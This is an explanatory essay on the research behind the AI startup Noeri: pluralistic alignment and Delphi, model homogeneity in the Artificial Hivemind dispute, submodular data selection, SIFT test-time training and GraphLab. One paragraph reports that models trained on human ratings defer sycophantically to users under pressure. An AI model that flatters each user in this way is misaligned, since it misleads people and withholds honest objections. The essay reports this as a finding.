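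*Minifinetuning* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model for a new domain always erodes its general ability, and more so when there is little data. The paper's method, a form of self-distillation, gains two to ten times as much specialisation for each unit of general ability lost. The loss would matter to an insurer if its letter-reading model became worse at following unusual instructions, though perhaps not if it became worse at poetry. According to Morrison's Stanford profile, *Catalyzing Discovery*, Choi criticises the usual training after a model's first stage for narrowing its responses.

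### How little data a domain needs

A central question in Noeri's research aim *Own* is how little data a domain needs. The link between that aim and these methods is an inference from the work of two members of Noeri's founding team. Jaehun Jung led Impossible Distillation and Prismatic Synthesis, and Ximing Lu worked on both and on symbolic knowledge distillation.

Their results suggest that a domain may need very little data from people but a great deal from machines. West and colleagues needed 100 sample events and 10,000 quick judgements, then trained on millions of statements. The maths model needed no new human labels, but it did need a million worked solutions. In Morrison's profile, Choi hopes for something closer to a driver who learns in San Francisco and can drive in Oklahoma without millions of new examples. These methods still need a great many examples, but they make them easier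 to produce.

These methods also depend on an easy and reliable check, which some business tasks lack. For the insurer, a program could test whether a summary of a claim letter follows from the letter, much as Jung's filter tests a paraphrase. It is harder to check whether a claim deserves an assessor, because the main evidence is past staff decisions. Real letters also resemble one another, and Prismatic Synthesis found that quantity matters most when examples are similar. A firm with few letters might have to generate more, and would then rely on the large model for what a claim letter contains.

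The experiments support one part of the technical bet, that a small model can match a larger one on a narrow job. They do not compare a student with today's frontier models, and Jung and colleagues compared their maths model with others of its own size, not with the full R1. Terms of use may also limit a customer's choice of teacher. OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade using its model's output to develop competing models, one reason Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca. An open-weight teacher with a permissive licence would be the safer choice for writing training data.

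## Plural values and plural AI systems

The filters in the distillation work depend on questions with checkable answers. Moral questions often have no such answer, because people who agree on every fact may still judge a case differently. Choi's group encountered this problem in 2021 with Delphi, a language model that gives moral judgements on everyday situations. Her later research on pluralistic alignment addresses it directly, and the founders use some of the vocabulary from that research in their vision for Noeri.

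### Delphi and its critics

Liwei Jiang, one of Choi's doctoral students, led the work on *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The group combined several existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements, then fine-tuned a language model to predict the judgement from a description of the situation. Small changes in a description can reverse the judgement. For example, helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

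People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3. The comparison was uneven because GPT-3 answered without any examples, while Delphi had trained on more than a million. An answer also counted as correct if the raters agreed with it, so the score doesn't measure whether Delphi was right in any deeper sense. Visitors to a public demonstration soon found bad answers, including some that changed with the race of the person described.

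Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critical response the same year. Broadly, they objected that Delphi presented the averaged opinions of crowd workers as moral advice. The training data recorded what particular people thought, but training merged those opinions, so Delphi labeled an action wrong without showing who had judged it or how many had disagreed.

Delphi's developers replied that they meant to describe how people judge, and that nobody should take the model's answers as advice. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, presents Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to build ethical principles from people's judgements of particular cases, and it recommends combining such judgements with explicit principles. It also acknowledges Delphi's limited cultural awareness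 and pervasive biases.

This reply deals well with the complaint that Delphi claimed too much authority, but it does less to address the averaging. Even an accurate forecast of American opinion hides disagreement if it gives one answer to a question that divides Americans 60 to 40.

### Three ways to be pluralistic

Taylor Sorensen, Choi and colleagues set out alternatives in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which defines three kinds of pluralism. The question of whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill adults end their lives can illustrate all three. Suppose that in some country 65% of people say yes, 25% say no and 10% are undecided.

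- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. The model would explain the case for letting patients choose, the worry about pressure on vulnerable people, the religious objections and the compromises that some countries have tried.
- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that somebody specifies. If a user asked for the position of a Catholic hospital, the model would give that position with the hospital's own reasons, and it would do equally well for a group campaigning to change the law.
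- *Distributional pluralism* means matching the spread of opinion in a population. If researchers put the question to the model 1,000 times, it would say yes about 650 times, no about 250 times and that it was undecided about 100 times.

The last definition makes it easy to see how ordinary scoring can produce an averaged model. Let $p_y$ be the share of people who give answer $y$, and $q_y$ the probability that the model gives it. The chance that the model agrees with a randomly chosen person is

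$$\sum_y p_y\,q_y.$$

If 65% of a population would answer yes to a question and the rest split 25% and 10% between two other answers, a model that matches the population agrees with a randomly chosen person $0.65^2+0.25^2+0.10^2$ of the time, or 49.5%. A model that always says yes agrees 65% of the time. Anyone who selects models by how often they agree with individual raters will therefore prefer the second model, even though it never gives the minority answers. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence, from their own experiments and other people's, that standard alignment training might reduce distributional pluralism.

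The three aims can also conflict. A view that 2% of people hold might get a full paragraph from an Overton-pluralistic model but almost never appear in a distributional model's answers. A steerable model lets users choose which view it reflects, including users with repugnant views. Deciding which answers are reasonable enough for the Overton list is also a contested moral judgement.

It also matters whose opinions the model should reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this question separately from the choice among the three aims, and distinguishes between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. The 65% in the example might be 30% in another country. Delphi had a fairly clear reference group, American survey participants, but the first version of the work did not make that limit prominent enough.

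Even a model with the right spread of answers can fail in a single conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes how models trained on human ratings tend to defer to the user, and reports the effect in two frontier models when prompts were designed to pressure them. A supporter and an opponent of assisted dying might each come away thinking the model agreed with them. Its answers would vary across the population, but neither person would have heard a serious objection.

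### How alike are different models?

Jiang and Choi later studied the related problem of whether language models give varied answers to questions that have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 requests of this kind, such as requests for ideas or for a short piece of creative writing, from a public record of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They call the dataset Infinity-Chat.

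In one of their main experiments, 25 models each answered the same request 50 times, with settings that allowed the wording to vary. To compare answers, the researchers used a program that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

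Answers from a single model were much closer together. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor involving time, models from different companies repeatedly wrote that time is a river. In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to a request and picked the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models.

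They also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 compare each of 500 pairs, which gave 31,250 judgements. The raters often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues then checked reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and other automatic judges. These scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. This suggests that variety could disappear in training if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, because training on those scores would teach a model to stop giving the other. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, and they list shared training data and memorised text among the other possibilities.

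#### The dispute over the measurements

Some of these figures look less striking after a reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They mainly object to the comparison with unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will score as more similar than a metaphor and a chemistry answer, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic and format.

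For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8 in a test of a method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, a far smaller excess than the original comparison implied.

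They also reject the claim that the time metaphors fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In data from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. This correction makes the models look even more alike on that question. Answers from a set of 15 newer models weren't much more varied, with the river appearing in 80.5%. But time was an unusually favourable example for showing similarity, since its answers were among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

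Neither study has a good human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also use that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from online workers for a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The most practical disagreement is about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety just by changing the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The new instructions clearly made the wording more varied, but it is doubtful that they produced many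 new ideas.

### The founders' essay joins three claims

Choi and Guestrin's essay, "The Plural of Intelligence", extends the idea of plurality from a model's answers to the whole AI industry. They imagine intelligence growing in countless forms, as life and culture do, and being built and owned by the people who know their own problems best. They fear the alternative of a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that belongs to a few owners and "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots".

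In a passage Wheatley quotes, they also compare a centralised AI to a consultant who advises every competitor, can change the terms at will and can never join the staff. Few companies, they argue, would rely on such a consultant for their core operations. Guestrin had made a similar point at an investors' summit in September 2026, saying that one or two companies cannot be allowed to control the future of intelligence.

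Noeri's plural name expresses the same hope. The company explains the name as "a pluralistic ecosystem of gifted minds", and its biography of Choi lists pluralistic alignment among the subjects she has worked on. The company does not say that its product uses methods from that research, so her work on values is connected to the business mainly by outlook and vocabulary.

The essay argues that AI should reflect people's differences, that there should be many kinds of AI, and that many people and organisations should own them. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

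| Claim | A case that meets this claim alone |
|---|---|
| Diversity of values | One company's general model that answers faithfully from many viewpoints |
| Diversity of systems | One company that runs hundreds of unlike agents, all following its own values |
| Dispersed ownership | A thousand firms that each own a copy of the same model |

The case for diverse values gives only limited support to the case for diverse systems. Each definition in the *Roadmap* describes something a single model could do in principle. An Overton-pluralistic model is almost by definition a single model that presents many views. A hospital and a campaign group could share a steerable model and give it different instructions.

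In practice, separate models may do this better. Choi also worked on *Modular Pluralism* (2024), in which a large model consults smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. This design improved all three kinds of pluralism in the paper's tests, and a community that the large model represents badly can add its own model. The paper is probably the closest link between Choi's research on values and an argument for many systems, although its design keeps a general model at the centre and Noeri does not cite it when explaining its product.

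Organisations also differ in their values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats the differences between their decision policies as a case for steerable pluralism, but finds it difficult to check whether a model follows a given policy. In one area of decision-making, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well their process matched the organisation's. Suppose two insurers approve the same share of claims, but one gives customers the benefit of the doubt and the other mostly tries to avoid lawsuits. A model could reproduce either insurer's past decisions while following the wrong policy, and the error would show only in an unusual case. This is a reason to inspect how an agent decides, but it doesn't settle whether the insurers need separate models or just separate instructions.

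Differences in knowledge seem to be a better argument for separate systems than differences in values. Noeri's home page calls "our differences" the source of collective intelligence, and those differences include what people know as well as what they value. An insurer has years of letters and corrections that no general model has been trained on. Training on them could produce a really different system, which would be worthwhile even without any moral disagreement.

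The step from plural values to dispersed ownership is more political. Whoever controls a model decides which viewpoints it will adopt, how it describes the ones it rejects and whether either policy changes. Someone who trusts the current owner might still not want one owner to hold all that power. This concern seems to be the essay's strongest reason for dispersed ownership that doesn't depend on the commercial case for a company owning its AI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes the related criticism that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite.

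But spreading ownership among many companies doesn't necessarily spread it among the people their AIs affect. The insurer's agent would reflect the insurer's idea of a fair claim. Claimants might have a different idea, but they would own no part of the agent and have no say in its training. A thousand company-owned AIs could represent a thousand managements quite well and leave customers, employees and patients unrepresented. Pluralistic alignment began as a concern for everyone AI affects, a much larger group than Noeri's customers.

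### Many owners can share a blind spot

The Hivemind study complicates the essay's argument because the models it tested were built and owned by several competing companies, yet gave similar answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining different models may therefore add less variety than people expect. Companies that adapt the same few models could well produce even more similar answers than these competitors, which trained their own models from scratch.

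Language models can also be more closely related than their names suggest. The small maths model from *Prismatic Synthesis* and the DeepSeek model it beat both learned, directly or through another model, from DeepSeek R1's output. Noeri's customers will also often start from a model that other firms use.

Suppose three insurers' models each misread 10% of claim letters, and someone combines them by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong on only 2.8% of letters:

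$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028.$$

Suppose all three models inherited the same weakness from a common base model. They all fail on 8% of letters, perhaps those in a regional dialect, and their remaining mistakes are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the vote is now wrong on about 8.1% of letters. Adding more models with the same base can't bring that below 8%. A customer who switched insurers to escape the problem would face it there too.

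Fine-tuning could remove a shared blind spot if the owner's data exposed it. An insurer in the region where the dialect is spoken would have many letters written in it, and its staff would correct the model's mistakes. An insurer elsewhere would have few such letters. The results on imitation by Gudibande and colleagues suggest that modest fine-tuning leaves most of a model's original knowledge unchanged, and any gaps the new data don't cover probably remain too.

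Choi and Guestrin could fairly answer that the Hivemind result supports their diagnosis. General models meant to please everybody have converged, and specialised models that learn from different private data might avoid this convergence. The study tested general models on open-ended requests, so the similarity of their answers doesn't show how often specialised agents would make the same business mistakes. A direct test would be to fine-tune models for several firms, some from one base model and some from different ones, and count how often they fail on the same cases. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues ran such a test.

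Dispersed ownership may still help after someone discovers a mistake. A firm that owns its model can retrain it without persuading a distant supplier that the regional dialect matters, and other firms can copy the fix. This works even if the models start out alike. But someone has to notice the failure, which is harder when every model a firm might use for comparison shares it.

### A large laboratory also argues for many agents

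Others share the founders' doubt that the future of AI lies in a single giant system. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The DeepMind Institute, which is tied to Google's AI laboratory, published the essay two months before Noeri's launch. The essay presents their own view, not necessarily the laboratory's policy, though Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google.

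Their reasons overlap with Noeri's. They point to major transitions in the history of life, such as the move from single-celled to multicellular organisms, and expect the next leap in intelligence to be social as well. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, they describe an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. They also think a good arrangement of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. This view is close to Noeri's technical bet, and they work at a company that sells one of the leading general models.

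Diversity of systems is therefore compatible with concentrated ownership. Google could run a society of thousands of agents on its own computers, with its own models in most of the roles, and match much of what Bratton and colleagues describe. The biological comparison doesn't imply anything about who should own the parts, since all the cells of a body have nearly the same genes.

James Evans of the University of Chicago has worked on both sides of this question. He co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, which warned about an engineering elite. In March 2026, as a member of a Google research team, he rejected the idea of a single, godlike machine mind in a paper with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who also co-wrote the DeepMind Institute essay. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls that idea "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".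 The view that intelligence is social can thus appear both in criticism of concentrated power and in research from one of the largest technology companies.

Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, adds that if an agent's ability comes from the arrangement of models, tools and permissions, a named person has to answer for the whole arrangement. Noeri's approval step at least means a customer has someone who agreed to each change, but that person may know much less about a weakness that came with the base model.

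## Choosing which data to collect when each observation costs something

An insurer can use its private letters to make its AI different from a competitor's, but people must first read and correct the letters and train the AI on them, which costs money. If staff have time to check only 200 of 20,000 letters, it matters which 200 they check. Guestrin began working on this kind of choice in the 2000s, with sensors rather than letters. His main collaborator was Andreas Krause, then his doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and now a professor at ETH Zurich. Krause is on Noeri's founding team, as is Jonas Hübotter, a researcher in Krause's group who has applied the same ideas to language models.

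### Splitting a large decision problem into small parts

Guestrin finished his doctorate on planning under uncertainty at Stanford in 2003, under Daphne Koller. Suppose an administrator looks after 40 computers in a ring. Each computer either works or doesn't, a broken one makes the next one more likely to fail, and the administrator can restart one at a time. The ring has $2^{40}$ possible states, about 1.1 trillion, and a standard planning method has to work out how good each one is.

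However, each computer's next state depends only on its present state, on one neighbour and on whether the administrator restarts it. That makes eight cases per computer and 320 for the whole ring. Researchers call a problem with this kind of short description factored. The short description doesn't make planning easy by itself, because the value of a state can still depend on all 40 computers at once. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues therefore approximated the value of a state $x$ as a sum of small terms,

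$$V(x) \approx \sum_j a_j\,h_j(x),$$

where each $h_j$ looks at only a few computers and the planner has to find the multipliers $a_j$. They showed how to find these without going through the states one by one, and in 2003 they reported results on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. The plan is only as good as the approximation, and most of the savings disappear if every part depends on many others.

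### Diminishing returns and greedy choice

The number of ways to pick 200 letters from 20,000 has more than 480 digits, so nobody can compare them all. What helps here is a different kind of structure, submodularity, which means that an addition helps less the more one already has. Let $F(S)$ be the value of a set of observations $S$. Then $F$ is submodular if, for every set $S$ inside a larger set $T$ and every $x$ outside $T$,

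$$F(S\cup\{x\})-F(S)\;\ge\;F(T\cup\{x\})-F(T).$$

With six places and three possible sensors, sensor A might cover places 1 to 4, B places 3 to 5, and C places 5 and 6. B covers three places on its own, but once A is installed, B adds only place 5, while C still adds two places.

A greedy method picks whatever adds the most at each step. With two sensors to place, it picks A and then C, and covers all six places. Ranking the sensors by their individual scores would have given A and B, which miss place 6.

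Greedy choice isn't always best. If one sensor covers places 2 to 5, another 1 to 3 and a third 4 to 6, the greedy method starts with the first and ends up with five places, although the other two would have covered six. But George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the loss has a limit. Suppose $F$ is submodular and monotone (an addition never lowers the value), and an empty set has value zero. If $G_k$ is the greedy choice of $k$ items, then

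$$F(G_k)\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\max_{|S|\le k}F(S),$$

which is about 63% of the best possible value.

The proof is short. At any stage, adding all $k$ items of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, the items' separate gains add up to at least that gap, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy method picks an item at least as good, so after $k$ steps the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best value, which is below $1/e$. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction of the best value for all such problems unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect.

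### Sensors in rooms, pipes and blogs

Guestrin and Krause found practical problems with this structure and made greedy choice fast enough for large ones. In work with Ajit Singh that first appeared in 2005, they asked where to put sensors so that the readings best predict conditions everywhere else. They used temperatures from 54 sensors in Intel's Berkeley research lab and rainfall records for 167 regions of the Pacific Northwest.

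A common earlier rule put each new sensor where the reading was most uncertain. This tends to push sensors to the edges of a room, where much of what they measure lies outside the area of interest. Guestrin, Krause and Singh instead picked the location where a reading would most reduce uncertainty about the places without sensors, and this generally gave better predictions. Adding a sensor can lower their score, which drops to zero when every location has one because there is nothing left to predict. They proved that the 63% guarantee still holds, less a small error, when there are far fewer sensors than possible locations.

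Drinking water was a much larger problem. For *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause, Leskovec, Guestrin and colleagues had to decide which junctions of a pipe network should have sensors to detect poison. If $p_i$ is the probability of contamination event $i$, and $r_i(s)$ is the harm that a sensor at $s$ would prevent in that event, they wanted a high value of

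$$F(S)=\sum_i p_i\,\max_{s\in S} r_i(s).$$

Only the most useful sensor counts in each contamination event, so a second sensor just downstream of the first adds little. The team simulated 3.6 million contaminations of one water network with 12,527 junctions. In a competition between research groups, no other design was better than the team's on every measure in 26 of the judges' 30 comparisons.

Plain greedy choice took about 30 hours to place 20 sensors, because it recalculated the gain from every junction at every step. The team cut this to about an hour with an algorithm called CELF (cost-effective lazy forward selection), which Jure Leskovec, Krause, Guestrin and colleagues published in 2007 in *Cost-Effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*. It relies on the fact that a gain can only shrink as the set grows, so an old gain is an upper limit on the current one:

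1. Calculate each candidate's gain on its own, sort the candidates by gain and pick the top one.
2. Recalculate the gain of the candidate that is now at the top.
3. If it still beats every old figure below it, pick it, because none of the others can have improved.
4. If not, move it down to its new position and go back to step 2.

After picking A in the six-place example, CELF would recalculate B's gain, which falls from three to one, and then C's, which stays at two. It could ignore a hundred more sensors if each covered only one place. Michel Minoux had described this shortcut in 1978. The 2007 team extended it to observations with different costs and showed that it applied to many problems.

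One problem was choosing which blogs to read to hear of stories before they spread widely. The data covered 45,000 blogs and 10.5 million posts from 2006, and the CELF algorithm ran up to 700 times faster than a plain greedy algorithm. The first blog it picked, Instapundit, earned about 13% of the maximum score. The second added about 5 percentage points, and the third added about 4.

The team could also check how good a particular selection was, because no set of $k$ blogs can score more than the current score plus the $k$ largest remaining gains. This check showed that their choice of 100 blogs was within 15% of the best possible score, while the general guarantee allows a 37% loss.

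### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee doesn't apply when observations are worth more together than separately. Suppose someone wants to know the weight of a parcel sealed in a box. Weighing an identical empty box gives no information about the parcel, and weighing the full box gives only a rough idea, but the two readings together give the exact answer. The second reading is worth more after the first, which violates the inequality. Something similar could happen in an insurer's files if a clause makes sense only alongside a definition in another document.

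When observations differ in cost, a greedy method can do badly whether or not it takes cost into account. Suppose the budget is 100, one observation costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 100 and is worth 100. A greedy method that picks the observation with the most value per unit of cost takes the cheap one and can no longer afford the other, so it ends with 2 instead of 100. Ignoring cost can be just as bad, since one expensive observation may use up a budget that would have bought a hundred cheap ones. Leskovec and colleagues ran both versions and kept the better result, which guarantees about 32% of the best possible value.

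The greedy method can also do very badly when the goal is to protect against the worst case. Suppose there are two possible contaminations and three sensors. The first sensor detects only the first contamination, the second detects only the second, and the third has a 1% chance of detecting either. The first two sensors each miss one contamination entirely, so the greedy method picks the third. Adding either of the others still leaves a 1% chance of detection in the worst case, while the first two together would always detect the contamination. Krause, Guestrin and two colleagues studied this problem in 2007 and proposed another algorithm, which may need a few more sensors than the original limit.

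The mathematics, even where it holds, applies only to the chosen score on the available data. In the blog study, when each post counted toward the limit, the algorithm favoured small blogs that had happened to do well before, and its choices did worse on later stories. An insurer that picked letters based on last year's mistakes could have the same problem.

### From sensors to training examples

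In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024), Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues applied this way of thinking to fine-tuning. Krause was the senior member of the team. Their method, a form of test-time training, finds texts related to each prompt in a large store and trains the model for one step on each text before the model answers. Nobody has to label the texts, but each training step takes computing time while the user waits.

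The usual method picks the texts most similar to the prompt, which often repeat one another. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question about Michael Jordan's age and how many children he has. The two most similar texts give his age and his date of birth. The new method, SIFT, picks one text that gives his age and another that gives the number of his children.

SIFT greedily chooses the texts that leave the least uncertainty about the response. It turns the prompt $x^*$ and each text into an embedding of length 1 and estimates the uncertainty that remains after training on a set $X$ as

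$$\sigma_X^2(x^*) = 1-\mathbf{k}^\top (K+\lambda' I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ lists how similar each chosen text is to the prompt, the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between the chosen texts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The subtracted term grows when the texts are relevant and shrinks when they duplicate each other. The setting $\lambda'$ controls how much repeated texts add to that term.

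A single text with similarity $c$ to the prompt removes $c^2/(1+\lambda')$ of the uncertainty, and two copies of it remove $2c^2/(2+\lambda')$. No number of copies can remove more than $c^2$. In the main experiments $\lambda'$ was 0.01, so one copy achieves 99.0% of that limit and two achieve 99.5%. A different text is therefore nearly always a better choice than a second copy, unless nothing else in the store is relevant. If $\lambda'$ were 1, the figures would be 50% and 67%, and a second copy would be more useful.

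Hübotter and colleagues tested SIFT on the Pile, a varied collection of text, with 210 million passages to choose from. For each test passage, they took the 200 most similar texts, used SIFT to pick 50 of them and measured how well the model predicted the passage after training on those 50. The table gives the model's prediction error as a percentage of its error before this training, so lower is better. GPT-2 here is the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and Phi-3 is a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion.

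| Source of the text | GPT-2, most similar | GPT-2, SIFT | Phi-3, most similar | Phi-3, SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code (GitHub) | 42.1 | 30.0 | 80.8 | 46.5 |
| US patents | 80.3 | 62.9 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Grant applications (NIH) | 84.9 | 53.8 | 100.1 | 98.6 |
| Wikipedia | 66.3 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Court opinions | 64.1 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 |
| School-level maths | 69.6 | 69.7 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
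| All sources | 78.3 | 73.5 | 91.6 | 85.7 |

SIFT helped overall with both models, but the benefit varied a lot by source. It made almost no difference on court opinions or maths, and the large gain on grant applications nearly vanished with Phi-3. The Phi-3 test used only about 180 passages across all sources, so its results for each source are rough. In an extreme case of redundancy, the team trained GPT-2 on the single most similar text 50 times, and its error rose to 133% of its level before that training.

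With SIFT, Phi-3 predicted the Pile better than Gemma 2 27B, which is seven times its size. This is encouraging for Noeri's technical bet, although Phi-3 could look up and train on related passages and Gemma could not. A fairer comparison is with Phi-3 given the same texts in its prompt. Test-time training beat that by only 1.4 points overall, which is within the margin of error. It was about 25 points better on code and maths, but slightly worse on several other sources. All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is different from handling a claim correctly.

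The theory is less secure here than for the water pipes. Hübotter and colleagues assume that SIFT's reduction in uncertainty is submodular and apply the 63% guarantee. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail in theory, as it does for the parcel and the box. In practice they saw the gains shrink as SIFT added texts, which is good evidence for the assumption but doesn't prove it, because submodularity has to hold for every pair of sets. The guarantee also covers only the estimated uncertainty, which had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's actual error. That is enough to help decide when further training is no longer worth the time, but far too weak to reliably predict the error on any one prompt.

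### Whether Noeri uses such selection

Noeri has not stated that it selects training examples in this way. Its research aims include learning at test time, which SIFT was built for, and learning from feedback, which Krause and Hübotter have also worked on. The aims don't mention choosing examples to avoid redundancy. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), posted a week after the launch, describes a loop that improves "the data, the harness, and the models", where the harness is the software around a model. Improving the data could include this kind of selection, but it could equally mean generating new examples or removing bad ones. The connection is therefore an inference from Krause and Hübotter's place on the team and the shared aim of learning at test time.

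It would be a natural method for the company to try. Most of an insurer's 20,000 letters might be about cracked windscreens, and a selection that accounts for redundancy would keep staff from checking the same simple case repeatedly. SIFT chooses texts for one prompt at a time, but Hübotter and colleagues say it extends easily to a set of examples representing a whole task. Selection can't make up for what the files lack, though. If the insurer has just begun to cover floods and has no flood claims on record, the model can't learn to handle one from the old letters, and the insurer will have to collect new data.

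## Guestrin's machine-learning software and the company Apple bought

The CELF algorithm saved time by recalculating a sensor's gain only when the new figure could affect the next choice. In 2009 Guestrin's group at Carnegie Mellon began GraphLab, a project that similarly reduced unnecessary recalculation in many other machine-learning algorithms. GraphLab grew into a company that Apple bought in 2016. By that time Guestrin had also written XGBoost with Tianqi Chen, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Noeri's home page mentions both the company and XGBoost as credentials, and says that anyone who has built a machine-learning model has probably used Guestrin's work. It does not say that Noeri's product contains any of this software.

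### GraphLab and repeated computation on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as web pages joined by links or viewers joined to the films they have rated. Many machine-learning algorithms give each node a value, then repeatedly update it using the values of neighbouring nodes until the values settle.

PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, is a simple example. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. With $n$ pages, the rank of page $v$ is

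$$R(v)=\frac{\alpha}{n}+(1-\alpha)\sum_{u\to v} w_{uv}\,R(u),$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a reader jumps to a random page, and $w_{uv}$ is the share of page $u$'s links that lead to $v$. Suppose there are four pages and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A page receives 0.05 whatever links to it. If one page with rank 0.3 links only to it, and another with rank 0.2 gives it one of two links, its rank is $0.05+0.8\,(0.3+0.1)=0.37$. When either of those two ranks changes, this one has to change too.

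The standard tool for very large datasets at the time was MapReduce, a Google design that most people used through a free version called Hadoop. A MapReduce program applies one function to every item separately, such as counting the words on each web page, and then combines the results. This works well when the items don't depend on one another. Low, Bickson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *GraphLab* that it suits a calculation like PageRank badly, because each page's score depends on other pages' scores and the whole calculation has to run many times. MapReduce had no direct way to express repetition, and its usual versions spent a lot of time on disk storage and on guarding against machine failures. Researchers could write their own parallel code instead, but then each team had to solve the same coordination problems again.

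In GraphLab, the programmer writes an update function that runs at a single node. It can read and change the data at that node, on its edges and at its neighbours. For PageRank, the system works like this:

1. GraphLab takes a page from a list of pages waiting for an update.
2. The update function reads the current ranks of the pages that link to it and calculates its new rank.
3. If the rank has changed by more than a set amount, the function adds the page's neighbours to the list.
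4. GraphLab continues until the list is empty, with many processors working through it at once.

The software therefore keeps updating the parts of the graph that are still changing. In one PageRank test, most pages needed only one update and about 3% needed more than ten.

Running updates at the same time is risky because a node might read a neighbour's data while another processor is halfway through changing it. GraphLab offered three levels of protection. The strictest never updated two nodes at once if they shared a neighbour, while the loosest protected only the node being updated and allowed the most parallel work. When the team let updates interfere with one another on a film-rating problem, the errors fluctuated instead of settling.

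Google also had a system for graphs, called Pregel. It worked in rounds, so every machine had to wait for the slowest one before starting the next round. A node in Pregel could use only the data its neighbours sent, so a page whose rank had stopped changing had to keep sending that rank in case a neighbour needed it. A GraphLab update could read the rank directly.

#### Measured speed-ups

The first version of GraphLab ran on one computer with 16 processors. In *Distributed GraphLab*, Low, Bickson and colleagues (2012) extended it to as many as 64 machines rented from Amazon. They tested it on three tasks and compared it with Hadoop and with programs written by hand in MPI, a low-level system for passing data between machines.

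| Task | Size of graph | Compared with Hadoop | Compared with hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Netflix film ratings | 0.5 million nodes, 99 million edges | 40 to 60 times faster | About as fast |
| Sorting noun phrases into types, such as foods | 2 million nodes, 200 million edges | 20 to 30 times faster | Clearly slower |
| Labelling regions of a video | 10.5 million nodes, 31 million edges | Not tested | Not tested |

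Part of the advantage over Hadoop came from moving less data. If a viewer had rated 100 films, the Hadoop program made 100 copies of that viewer's data in every round, one for each film. GraphLab sent at most one copy to each machine that needed it. On the film ratings, GraphLab also reached a low error with roughly half the work when it updated only the parts that still needed updating.

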